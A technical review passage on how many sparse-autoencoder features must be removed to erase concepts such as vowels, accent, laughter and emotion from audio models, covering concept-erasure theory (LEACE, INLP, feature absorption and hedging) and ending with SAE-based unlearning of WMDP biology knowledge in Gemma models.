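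Aparin and colleagues report that the unpenalised probe converges poorly and is unstable, which follows from how logistic regression works. Suppose the probe has enough weights to separate the training recordings perfectly, and it outputs +*s* for every "A" and −*s* for every other letter. Its average loss is then ln(1 + e^(−*s*)), which is 0.31 when *s* is 1, 0.007 when *s* is 5 and 0.00005 when *s* is 10. Multiplying all the weights by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss, so no set of weights is best, and the final weights depend on when the stopping rule ends training. A penalty on large weights prevents this, because beyond some point increasing the weights adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss.

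After 1,152 removals, 4,992 features remain, probably still many more than the number of training recordings. If each speaker said every letter seven times, which would fit the 5:2 split, there would be 910 recordings, 650 of them for training. The probe could then probably still fit the training recordings perfectly at the point where it fails on the test recordings. With several thousand training examples, it might find a rule for "A" in the same 4,992 features that also worked on new recordings, and erasing the concept would then take more removals.

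The count from the penalised probe is therefore probably too low. The count of 1,152 could be too high or too low, since instability may also make a probe fail early. The evidence suggests that erasing a vowel from this SAE takes at least hundreds of features, but it does not support a figure as precise as 19 percent.

### Five voices and one dictionary

Each speaker appears in the same proportion in the training and test recordings, so the probe never has to recognise a vowel in an unfamiliar voice. Cox, Harvey and colleagues (2008) warn in *The challenge of multispeaker lip-reading* that lip-reading results from such a design are of limited use in real applications. In an erasure experiment, the design could raise or lower the number of features that have to be removed. A probe trained on all five speakers can use features that respond only to the way one of them says "A", and the experimenter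 then has to remove those as well. But the same ranking may miss features that carry "A" in other people's voices, so an SAE edited to erase "A" for these five speakers might leave it recognisable in a sixth.

Evidence from outside SAE research suggests that vowels may be hard to erase at this layer. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports results from linear probes trained to identify phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, in HuBERT and a similar model, wav2vec 2.0. In HuBERT, probe accuracy rises from 46 percent before the first layer to 70 percent at layer 1 and 87 percent at layer 12, compared with 11.6 percent for always guessing the most common phoneme. The study also uses a linear method to remove phoneme information from the activations, but a probe still does better than chance afterwards. Since that method uses no SAE, the large number of features needed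 to erase "A" may be due to how HuBERT stores speech sounds as well as how the SAE divides them up.

The count also comes from a single training run. Aparin and colleagues trained a second SAE on the same activations from a different random starting point. They counted two features, one from each SAE, as a match if they fired together on more than half of the frames where either fired. At layer 12, 3,164 of the 6,144 features had a match on recordings of people reading aloud, 2,267 on music and 1,826 on sound effects. Nearly half of the features therefore had no match even on speech, so erasing "A" from the second SAE might take noticeably more or fewer than 1,152 features.

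Other researchers could partly check this. Aparin and colleagues have released their SAEs for all twelve layers of HuBERT-base, but deliberately left out the training and probing code. To repeat the vowel test, researchers would have to rebuild the probe from the written description, including the unpenalised version, which was hard to train.

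## How many features do laughter, background noise and accent take?

Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 of 6,144 features to erase accent. They ran the same test for background noise but do not report a separate count. They found single features that detect laughter but did not test removal for it. In other audio studies, researchers have added laughter to synthetic speech with one feature, weakened emotions with six, and removed nearly 3,000 neurons at a time to delete a sound. None of these studies measures how many features must be removed before laughter becomes undetectable.

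### Gender, noise, accent and emotion

Aparin and colleagues tested four concepts that people can label across a whole recording. For each concept, they ranked the features and ran two tests. In the first, they kept only the top *k* features, set the others to zero, decoded the result and trained a new unpenalised probe on it. In the second, they set the top *k* to zero and kept the rest. For accents and emotions, they trained one probe per class to separate that class from the other four.

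| Task | Recordings | Features that carry most of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female speaker | 5,000 | 10 to 150 |
| Clean or noisy speech | 2,500 of each | 10 to 150 |
| Five accents | 1,500 of each | 500 to 3,000 |
| Five emotions (angry, happy, neutral, sad, surprised) | English part of the ESD corpus | 500 to 3,000 |

The two-class tasks need at most 2.4 percent of the dictionary, and the five-class tasks need 8 to 49 percent. Having more classes doesn't fully explain the gap. The longest list for a two-class task has 150 features, so five lists of that length, one per accent, would hold 750, but the five-class tasks need up to 3,000. Aparin and colleagues suggest that accent depends on several cues at once, including individual speech sounds, rhythm and intonation.

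They say complete removal takes roughly 2,000 features, many more than the number that carries most of the information. That number is 10 to 150 for the two-class tasks, so 2,000 is clearly many more. But 2,000 lies inside the range for the five-class tasks, so for accent the two numbers may be similar. They use accent as the example for the 2,000 figure, and gender and noise could take more or fewer. In all four tasks, removing top-ranked features had a faster effect than removing random ones.

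The accent count is not directly comparable with the 1,152 features for the spoken letter "A", because the probes read different inputs. The vowel probe read the feature values *f* themselves, while the accent probe read the decoded activation. Since decoding is linear, a probe with weights *w* on the decoded activation computes

w · (W_dec f + b_dec) = (W_decᵀ w) · f + w · b_dec

This is also a weighted sum of the feature values, so if both tests pool the frames of a recording in the same way, a probe on the features can reproduce any probe on the decoded activation. The reverse is not true, because 768 weights cannot set thousands of feature weights independently. With enough recordings, a probe on the features might therefore still detect accent after 2,000 removals. But the accent probe, with 768 weights and 7,500 recordings, is much easier to train than the vowel probe.

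Some of the 2,000 features may respond to particular voices rather than to accents. The accent recordings come from VCTK, where each speaker has one accent, so a probe can classify the accent by recognising the speaker unless it is tested on new speakers. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own VCTK probes in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. Two of their eleven accents, Welsh and New Zealand, have only one speaker each.

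Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system, and often needed only one feature to recognise an accent. They scored probes by ROC-AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random clip with the concept above a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Probes using one feature at layer 8 averaged 0.925 across the eleven accents. Koriagin and colleagues compared each accent with neutral clips from a different collection, so a feature that responded to VCTK's recording conditions would also have scored well. The range of 500 to 3,000 features comes from a harder task, in which Aparin and colleagues had to separate accents within the same collection.

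### Background noise

Recognising noise takes few features, but deleting them could damage other abilities, depending on what else they respond to. Aparin and colleagues studied this by sorting features into speech, music and other sounds. In one version of the test, they assigned a feature to a kind of audio if the share of recordings it fired in was at least 30 percentage points higher for that kind than for the others. They compared the three kinds together and in pairs.

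In most layers of HuBERT and Whisper, nearly all the features assigned to other sounds were also assigned to music, while the speech features formed a separate group. Removing noise features would therefore probably damage music but spare speech, although the noise experiment did not test music. The overlap may be partly due to the training data, which contained three times as much music as other sounds. A dictionary trained on more street and kitchen noise might have more features specific to those sounds.

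An older experiment on neurons shows how imprecise the removal of a sound can be. In *AND*, Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) described each neuron by captioning the clips that activated it most strongly and having a language model summarise the captions. To delete a sound such as water drops, they removed every neuron whose description contained that label. They did this for each of the 50 sounds in ESC-50, a standard collection, and measured how much the network's output scores changed for the target sound and for the other 49.

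Wu and colleagues tested three networks. One was AST, which learned from labelled sounds throughout. The other two were copies of BEATs, which first learned from unlabelled audio. The researchers then trained all of one copy on ESC-50 and only the last layer of the other. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average change in score for the target sound, then for the other sounds.

| Network | Neurons removed, average | Change after removal by description | Change after removing 3,000 random neurons |
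|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 | −10.73, −6.83 | −13.52, −13.48 |
| BEATs, fully trained on ESC-50 | 2,677 | −2.00, −0.51 | −0.55, −0.55 |
| BEATs, last layer only | 2,906 | −0.65, −0.55 | −0.72, −0.73 |

The fully trained BEATs gave the clearest result: the target's score fell about four times as much as the scores for the other sounds. In AST the target's score also fell more than the others, but the others fell a great deal too, and random removal lowered the target's score even more than targeted removal did. In the last network the method hardly worked. Wu and colleagues suggest that its neurons respond to more varied sounds and that other neurons can take over when some are missing.

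Wu and colleagues removed every neuron whose description included the sound's label, rather than removing neurons until a probe failed, so their counts don't show how many neurons must be removed to erase a sound. Removing the neurons for water drops from the fully trained BEATs also made it much worse at recognising similar sounds, such as a toilet flush and pouring water, while its recognition of unrelated sounds declined less.

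Noise can also stop features from firing when nobody has removed them. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audited seven audio networks that other systems reuse without further training. When they distorted the input to Whisper-S, the network's overall output kept roughly the same direction, but the SAE features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, and the classifier's score dropped more than in any other case. If features behave this way in other networks, a list of features compiled from clean recordings may miss those that carry the same concept in noisy ones.

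### Features that detect laughter

Aparin and colleagues searched for features that could each detect a labelled sound alone. Their reference set was 1,000 samples from five collections of speech and everyday sounds. For every feature that fired on a label, they tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 between its lowest and highest value and counted the label as detected when the feature's value exceeded the threshold. They scored the result with

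F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN count hits, false alarms and misses, as in the MCC. A feature counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold.

| Sound | Layers with a matching feature |
|---|---|
| Laughter | 1 to 6 in HuBERT; 1, 6 and 9 in Whisper |
| Whispering | 1 to 5 in HuBERT |
| Sighing and sneezing | various layers from 1 to 7 in both |
| Animal sounds, breathing | no reliable match |

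An F1 above 0.5 is a low threshold, because a feature can reach it by firing on just over a third of the laughter and on nothing else. The best whispering feature, at layer 4 of HuBERT, scored 0.6. If 50 of the 1,000 samples were whispered, a feature could reach that score by detecting 30 of them, missing 20 and firing on 20 samples that were not whispered. Deleting it would have little effect on the 20 whispered samples it missed.

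Trying thousands of features at many thresholds can also produce chance matches, especially for rare labels. If only two of the 1,000 samples contained a sneeze, a feature that responded most strongly to either one could score 0.67, and up to about a dozen of the 6,144 features would do so by chance. But chance matches would appear at every layer, and the laughter features in HuBERT appeared only in layers 1 to 6, which suggests they are real.

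Aparin and colleagues conclude that the network spreads animal sounds and breathing over many features. Another possible explanation for animal sounds is that the label is too broad. If dogs made up a fifth of the animal samples, a feature that fired on every dog bark and nothing else would score only 0.33. The team used a captioning model and a language model to describe what features respond to, and one description was "birds chirping". The SAE may well have clean features for particular animals that score too low for this search to find.

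Even if one feature detects laughter, a probe may still be able to recognise laughter from the other 6,143 after that feature is removed. The vowel experiment showed how much harder it can be to erase a concept than to find a feature that detects it.

### Adding laughter to synthetic speech

Koriagin and colleagues tested whether a laughter feature changes the speech that CosyVoice3 produces. The system contains a language model that reads the text and generates speech as a series of tokens, 25 per second of audio. At layer 20 of that model, they raised the value of that one feature on every speech token, decoded the result and let the system finish the speech. Across 40 voices reading 10 texts each, the average probability of laughter, as estimated by a separate classifier, rose from 0.015 to 0.791.

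This result shows that the feature can cause laughter, but not that laughter depends on it, because the experiment only added to the feature. Removing a concept requires blocking every route to the output, even if one route is enough to add it, and this SAE has more than one laughter feature. The steered feature is labelled "laughter-like vocal events", and another at the same layer is labelled "the sound of human laughter". Other features respond to written laughter markers in the text. The change was also extreme, since Koriagin and colleagues added 60 times the feature's own activation scale to get 0.791.

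The same set-up could not have measured the removal of laughter, because the unaltered speech contained almost none. A removal test would have to start from prompts that reliably produce laughter.

Their probes, trained to separate 500 laughter clips from 500 clips of neutral speech, suggest that laughter is spread over several features. Using all the SAE features, the probes reached a ROC-AUC of 1.000 at layers 12, 16 and 20. With only the best single feature, they scored 0.924, 0.929 and 0.695. So at layer 20, where one feature was enough to produce laughter, no single feature chosen this way detected it well. The perfect scores may partly reflect differences in recording quality, because the laughter and the neutral speech came from different collections.

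Pushing a feature below zero may replace a concept with its opposite. Koriagin and colleagues also steered a feature for the speaker's gender. A classifier's average probability that the voice was male was 0.629 for unaltered speech. It fell to 0.063 when they raised the feature and rose to 0.944 when they lowered it. Lowering the feature made the voices sound more clearly male, so it did not erase gender.

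### Weakening an emotion with six features

The closest result to a removal count for a vocal trait comes from another speech generator, IndexTTS2. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on its language model. To find the features for anger, they generated the same sentences in the same voices with angry and neutral delivery, then scored each feature by the share of angry sentences in which it fired minus the share of neutral ones. The top six features for anger all scored 1, meaning they fired in every angry sentence and in no neutral one. No feature appeared in more than one of the top-six lists for anger, happiness and sadness.

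To suppress an emotion, Du and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from its six features throughout the sentence. They tested this on 100 pairs of sentences per emotion and used a separate emotion-recognition model to score how close the result came to neutral speech, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Emotion suppressed | Six selected features | Six random features | One direction computed from labelled speech, no SAE |
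|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.939 | 0.841 | 0.915 |
| Happiness | 0.924 | 0.886 | 0.920 |
| Sadness | 0.941 | 0.939 | 0.933 |

The selected features clearly did better than random ones for anger, but for sadness the difference was 0.002, too small to show that the choice of features mattered. The comparison has no row for unaltered emotional speech, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much of each emotion they removed.

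The similarity score may also miss differences that people can hear. When Du and colleagues added anger to neutral speech, the selected features scored 0.912 and random ones 0.892. But when 20 listeners rated from 0 to 5 how well speech conveyed the intended emotion, they gave the selected features 3.22 and the random ones 1.82. The listeners rated added emotion, not suppressed emotion, so it is unclear whether they would have noticed a difference for sadness.

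Du and colleagues' six features for an emotion are not directly comparable with the 500 to 3,000 that Aparin and colleagues needed to recognise five emotions. Du and colleagues chose six in advance and measured how the speech changed. They did not check whether a retrained probe could still find the emotion in the activations. They also subtracted a fixed amount from each feature, which can push it well below zero instead of just switching it off. Their results suggest that the number of features needed depends on the emotion. Changing one feature was enough to make speech steadily more or less happy, while anger and sadness responded better to three or six. When they trained a larger SAE, with 10,240 features, the emotion features split into more pieces, so the same suppression might have taken more than six.

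### How the count varies between networks and layers

The number of features that hold a concept seems to depend on how the network was trained. In their audit of seven networks, Batra and colleagues found that CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match audio clips with written captions, concentrates the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average. The speech networks spread the evidence over more features, and more of those features responded to several concepts. The figure of eight counts the features that hold the evidence a classifier uses, so it is more comparable to the 10 to 150 of Aparin and colleagues than to their 2,000. It could mean that sounds are easier to erase from CLAP-HTSAT than from HuBERT, but a retrained probe might still detect them from fainter traces elsewhere in the dictionary.

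Measures of compactness can make a concept seem to depend on few features when many carry it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four networks, using recordings of 20 professional singers, and predicted acoustic properties such as pitch and loudness from the 2,048 features. Predicting each property took fewer dimensions with the SAE features than with the networks' own activations, and the sparser the SAE, the fewer it took. They describe this as expected, because when fewer features can be active at once, each must hold more of the information.

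Mariotte and colleagues made their predictions with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to zero. If ten features all tracked pitch equally well, Lasso could use one and give the other nine zero weight. Pitch would then appear to take one feature, although erasing it would mean removing all ten. Their claim that SAEs improve disentanglement is therefore about how few features are enough to predict a property, and they ran no removal test. They also found that properties with more varied values took more dimensions to predict. Accent may also take more dimensions, because it combines many cues.

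Results also depend on the layer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, a probe on HuBERT's activations identified the singing technique correctly 73.0 percent of the time at layer 3 and 59.8 percent at layer 12. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports a similar drop across many audio networks. In about half of the combinations of network and task, the last layer scored at least 10 points below a better layer, and the largest gaps were 24 to 38 points.

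In HuBERT, Aparin and colleagues erased the letter "A" at layer 12 but found matching features for laughter only in layers 1 to 6. The feature count for "A" is therefore weak evidence about laughter, even within the same network. A removal test for laughter would probably have to start in the early layers, where a single feature can detect it, and then be repeated in later ones, where the information may still be present but more scattered.

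## Why can one feature detect a concept when removing it takes hundreds?

Aparin and colleagues also ran their vowel test in reverse. They started with every feature switched off, switched features on one at a time in order of Fisher score, and trained a probe on the features that were on. One or two features were enough to tell a vowel from the others with high accuracy, although nearly erasing "A" from the same dictionary required deleting 1,152. One or two of HuBERT's own top-ranked neurons were also enough to identify a vowel.

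A probe can detect a concept from one good feature, but erasing the concept requires removing all the information about it, which the network encodes in many places. SAE training also increases the number of features to remove because it tends to divide a concept among more of them.

### Enough to detect and needed for removal

Suppose a probe can recognise laughter from any one of features 1, 2 and 3. Detection then takes one feature, but removal means deleting all three. If the probe instead needs features 1 and 2 together, detection takes two features, and deleting either one prevents it. In general, removal has to delete at least one feature from every set that is enough for detection, so it takes more deletions when there are more separate sets.

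Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use the same relation in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. For each image, they look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a classifier's prediction when they erase everything else, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the prediction. Keeping "harbour" alone preserved the prediction for some pictures of ships, while erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it for others. Every set of the first kind shares at least one concept with every set of the second, and one of their search algorithms uses this to find both. A single image can have hundreds or thousands of such sets.

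The method assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer. An ideal retrained probe satisfies this assumption because it can ignore any feature that doesn't help, but a probe trained on few examples may not, because it can overfit to useless features.

### A worked example with 101 features

In an invented example, half of a set of recordings contain laughter, and 101 features help to tell the two halves apart. Within each half, every feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and independent of the others. (This is a simplification, since real SAE features are zero most of the time.) Feature 1 averages 4 higher on recordings with laughter, and the other hundred each average 0.4 higher.

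The best linear probe gives each feature a weight equal to its difference in averages, δᵢ. Let d² be the sum of the squared differences:

d² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₀₁²

The probe's average output is then d² higher on laughter than on other recordings, and the output has a standard deviation of d within each group. The best threshold is halfway between the two averages, d/2 standard deviations from each, so the probe is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z.

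Feature 1 alone gives d = 4, so the accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7 percent. The hundred weak features together give d² = 100 × 0.16 = 16, so d and the accuracy are the same. The table shows the results of deleting feature 1 and then the weak features, retraining the probe each time.

| Features deleted | Weak features left | d² | Best probe's accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (and feature 1) | 32 | 99.8 |
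| 1 | 100 | 16 | 97.7 |
| 51 | 50 | 8 | 92.1 |
| 76 | 25 | 4 | 84.1 |
| 91 | 10 | 1.6 | 73.6 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.32 | 61.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 57.9 |

If laughter counts as erased when accuracy is 60 percent or less, the experimenter has to delete 100 of the 101 features. A search for individual laughter features would probably find only feature 1, since each weak feature alone gives only 57.9 percent accuracy.

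A probe has to estimate its weights from examples, which can make the count of deletions too low. Suppose ten weak features remain, along with 5,000 features unrelated to laughter. The best possible probe is still right 73.6 percent of the time. But a probe that estimates each weight as the difference in averages over 650 training recordings is right only about 56 percent of the time, because the 5,000 small errors in its weights outweigh the ten real differences. Laughter would then seem to be gone after at most 91 deletions. The count of 1,152 for "A" may be too low for the same reason.

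### Equal averages

The example follows a general rule that Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*. A linear probe can achieve no lower loss than a probe that always gives the same output if and only if every class has the same average activation. The rule holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises.

A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. When the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that output. So if all classes have the same average activation, the probe does no better than it would by giving that one output for every input. Conversely, if the averages differ, giving the probe a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

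Ablating some features leaves the others unchanged, so a probe that reads the features can fail completely only if every remaining feature has the same average on inputs with the concept as on inputs without it. Hardly any feature that fires on the test data will have exactly equal averages, so making the probe fail completely would require deleting nearly all of them, even those whose averages differ only slightly.

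If the probe reads the decoded activation instead, as in Aparin and colleagues' accent test, one feature's leftover signal can partly cancel another's, so erasing the concept can take fewer feature deletions.

### One projection can do the work of many deletions

A researcher who edits whole activations, and not one feature at a time, can make the averages equal in a single step. For a concept with two classes, the formula that Belrose and colleagues derive reduces to

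r(x) = x − δ · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · δ)

Here μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector w is proportional to the weights of the best least-squares probe for the concept. The formula uses that probe to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts the same amount of δ. This moves both class averages to μ while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

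*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction for two classes. For *k* classes, it removes at most *k* − 1. In the worked example, δ is 4 in the first position and 0.4 in each of the other hundred. Removing the direction of δ takes away half of feature 1's variance within each group and half a percent of each weak feature's. The best probe's accuracy then falls to exactly 50 percent, and 100 of the 101 dimensions remain. Deleting 100 features instead leaves one dimension, and a probe is still right 57.9 percent of the time.

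But projection mixes a little of every feature into each feature's value, so a person can no longer inspect the features one by one. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) say they aim to test SAEs, not to beat the best erasure methods.

### Why an older method needed 35 rounds

The removal method can also produce a large count. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no classifier works. They needed many rounds to remove gender from word vectors, and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

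More than one round is usually necessary because a classifier's direction generally isn't the difference between the averages. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers with variances 1 and 4, and laughter raises the average of each by 2. The best classifier gives the less noisy number four times the weight of the other and is right 86.8 percent of the time. After its direction is deleted, a new classifier is still right 64.5 percent of the time. Deleting the difference between the averages, which weights the two numbers equally, brings every linear classifier to 50 percent in one step.

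Experiments agree with the theory. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues removed gender from word vectors with one projection along the difference between the two gender classes' averages, and compared the result with 35 rounds of INLP. Linear classifiers predicted gender about equally badly after either method, but the single projection disturbed the rest of the space less, changing fewer words' nearest neighbours.

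Belrose and colleagues found a larger gap for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the language model BERT. With 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the activation's 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasing parts of speech hurt BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE, but at layer 6 with INLP. Belrose and colleagues argue that INLP removed so much that the damage is hard to attribute to parts of speech.

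The "dozens to hundreds" of directions for gender therefore came largely from INLP and don't show how widely gender is spread through the word vectors. Similarly, one direction in HuBERT's activations could separate "A" from the other letters about as well as any linear probe can, even though erasing "A" required deleting 1,152 SAE features.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

If a feature's average is the same with and without the concept, a linear probe can't use the feature to lower its loss, but other kinds of probe may still find the concept. Suppose a feature is 1 on every recording without laughter. On recordings with laughter, it is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time. Both averages are 1, so a logistic regression learns a weight of zero, but a nonlinear probe that checks whether the value is 1 makes no mistakes.

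Even a linear score can work here if the researcher judges it by something other than a convex loss. Counting every value below 0.5 as laughter detects nine out of ten laughs with no false alarms, and the ROC-AUC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same general point about ROC-AUC, so a researcher who reports that score may still detect a concept that LEACE has erased by its own definition.

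Ravfogel and colleagues found that much of the gender information in word vectors can survive erasure. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), linear accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. They had expected this, since INLP only aims to defeat linear classifiers.

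*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a nonlinear probe's gradients, rather than linear classifiers, to choose which directions to delete, but a different nonlinear probe might still detect the concept. Belrose and colleagues report that earlier erasers built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes did not generalise well to others. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

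An erased concept can also remain detectable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but still detectable among the nurses. This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues found with BERT. When they used LEACE to remove gender from its representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and a measure of how unevenly it recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the unevenness rose to 0.158.

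The network itself may make little use of the nonlinear traces. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. If the model could easily have used nonlinear traces instead, its error should have risen less.

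### How SAE training divides a concept

An SAE's training objective does not require one feature per concept. Researchers have described several ways in which training departs from this one-to-one match, and each can increase the number of features that must be removed to erase a concept.

**Feature splitting** occurs when an SAE learns several narrow features where a person expects one broad one, such as separate features for a giggle, a chuckle and a loud laugh. Each can detect its own kind of laugh precisely, but erasing laughter means deleting all of them.

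Splitting differs from duplication, which seems to be rare in HuBERT's SAE. On recordings of people reading aloud, Aparin and colleagues found that only 219 of the 6,144 features at the last layer had a near-duplicate, by the same overlap rule they used to compare two SAEs. The same test on Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma-2, found between 2,734 and 7,825 duplicates among 16,384 features, depending on the layer. Duplicates therefore can't account for the 1,152 deletions. The test would miss split features, however, because a giggle feature and a loud-laugh feature, for example, rarely fire on the same frame.

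*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes an example of feature absorption. An SAE feature seems to respond to cities in the United States, but it doesn't activate on New York or Detroit because those cities have their own features, which activate instead.

Absorption happens because it lowers the total feature activity, which SAE training penalizes. Suppose the activation for New York is the sum of a "US city" direction and a "New York" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. If each direction has its own feature, both features must fire at 1, for a total of 2. If the "New York" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone by firing at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a family of SAEs running from no absorption to full absorption,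 the activity penalty keeps falling as absorption increases, provided the specific concept ever occurs.

Experimenters can easily overlook absorbed features. Suppose 50 cities appear equally often, two of them are absorbed, and each feature has a value of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The general feature fires on 96 percent of the city examples and has a Fisher score of 24. The New York feature fires on 2 percent and scores 0.02, so it may rank below hundreds of features that have little to do with cities. The experimenter still has to delete the New York feature to erase "US city" completely, which also removes the network's information specific to New York.

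SAEs may also learn features for combinations of concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Till, who found that an SAE might add a "red triangle" feature to its features for "red" and "triangle", again because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. Erasing red then requires removing the combined feature as well. An SAE trained on speech could in principle learn a feature for a particular vowel in a particular kind of voice, which would also have to be removed to erase either concept.

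When a dictionary is too small to give every concept a feature, a concept without one can leak into the features of related concepts, which is called feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues showed this with an SAE that had a single feature and data made from two concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature represented only the first. When the second occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first's appearances, the feature's direction also included the second, at about a quarter of the first's strength. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the direction included a negative amount of the second. Mixing the concepts lowers the reconstruction error on average, but the feature no longer represents a single concept.

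Suppose an SAE has a feature for voices and none for laughter, and the voice feature's direction includes a laughter component a quarter as large as its voice component. If the encoder uses the same direction as the decoder, the feature's value is 0.97 on an ordinary voice and 1.21 on a laughing one. Because its average differs between the two groups, a strict test of whether laughter has been erased would require deleting the voice feature. If laughter had leaked into 50 features, all 50 would have to be deleted, along with the concepts they mainly represent.

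To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. Old features that had been hedging should lose whatever the new ones could now represent, so the researchers measured how far the old features' directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It decreased as the dictionary grew but was still present at 65,536 features.

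Hedging gets worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption gets worse in wide ones, so changing the dictionary size reduces one but worsens the other. Aparin and colleagues' dictionary of 6,144 features could have both problems. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging only in language models, and it is unknown how much any of these effects contributes to the count for "A".

### The part the SAE fails to rebuild

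In the worked example, suppose the experimenter adds the reconstruction error back, and the error contains one more independent signal whose average is 0.6 higher on laughter. After the experimenter deletes all 101 features, d is still 0.6 and the best probe is right 61.8 percent of the time, so deleting features cannot bring its accuracy down to 60 percent.

If the experimenter leaves the error out, the count covers only the part of the concept that the SAE rebuilds.

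Aparin and colleagues found that probes for gender, noise, accent and emotion did at least as well on the rebuilt activations as on the originals, and sometimes better on emotion. The SAE therefore kept enough information to recognise these concepts, but the reconstruction error could still hold a second copy of it. A researcher can check for a linear copy before deleting any features by training a linear probe on the error alone. That probe might miss nonlinear structure, and Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that the error can have such structure.

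## Is setting a feature to zero enough to remove knowledge from a language model?

Setting a feature to zero is probably not enough, at least when researchers zero only a few features. In an early study of hazardous biology knowledge, zeroing a relevant feature left a language model's answer unchanged, but forcing the feature to a large negative value changed it. Later methods also push features below zero or change the model's weights, but the model often regains much of the lost knowledge after a little more training on related text.

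Removing knowledge differs from erasing an accent. The accent is in the recording, so the network's activations carry it from the start. A fact about viruses is usually not in the question, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses for every input. Setting a feature to zero edits the activations, which can block the retrieval or disrupt the answer, but the fact stays in the weights.

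### One feature and one question

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested two small Google chat models, Gemma-2B and its successor Gemma-2-2B, on the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Gemma-2B answered 44 percent correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so if the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed almost another fifth correctly.

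To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers gave the model each question with its options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions it answered correctly every time. For Gemma-2B, 172 questions remained. This filter doesn't exclude questions the model can get right from the options alone. The longest option is correct in 42 percent of the biology questions, so a model that always picks it gets those right in any order. When the researchers left out the question itself, Gemma-2B still chose the correct option in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172.

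They then trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on the ninth of Gemma-2B's 18 layers and picked a feature that fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Their test question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The feature fires mainly on the correct option, A, which mentions selective pressure from human activity. The table shows the results of clamping the feature to different values wherever it fired.

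| Clamped value | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until the clamped value went below −30. The researchers also clamped randomly chosen features that fire on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but caused a lot of other damage.

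Clamping a feature from its value *f* to a new value *c* changes the activation by (*c* − *f*) times the feature's direction. This feature's highest value on the WMDP text was 10.88, so zeroing it subtracts only the feature's contribution, which is at most 10.88 times the direction. Clamping it to −20 subtracts between 20 and 30.88 times the direction, which removes that contribution and pushes the activation further away from the feature's direction.

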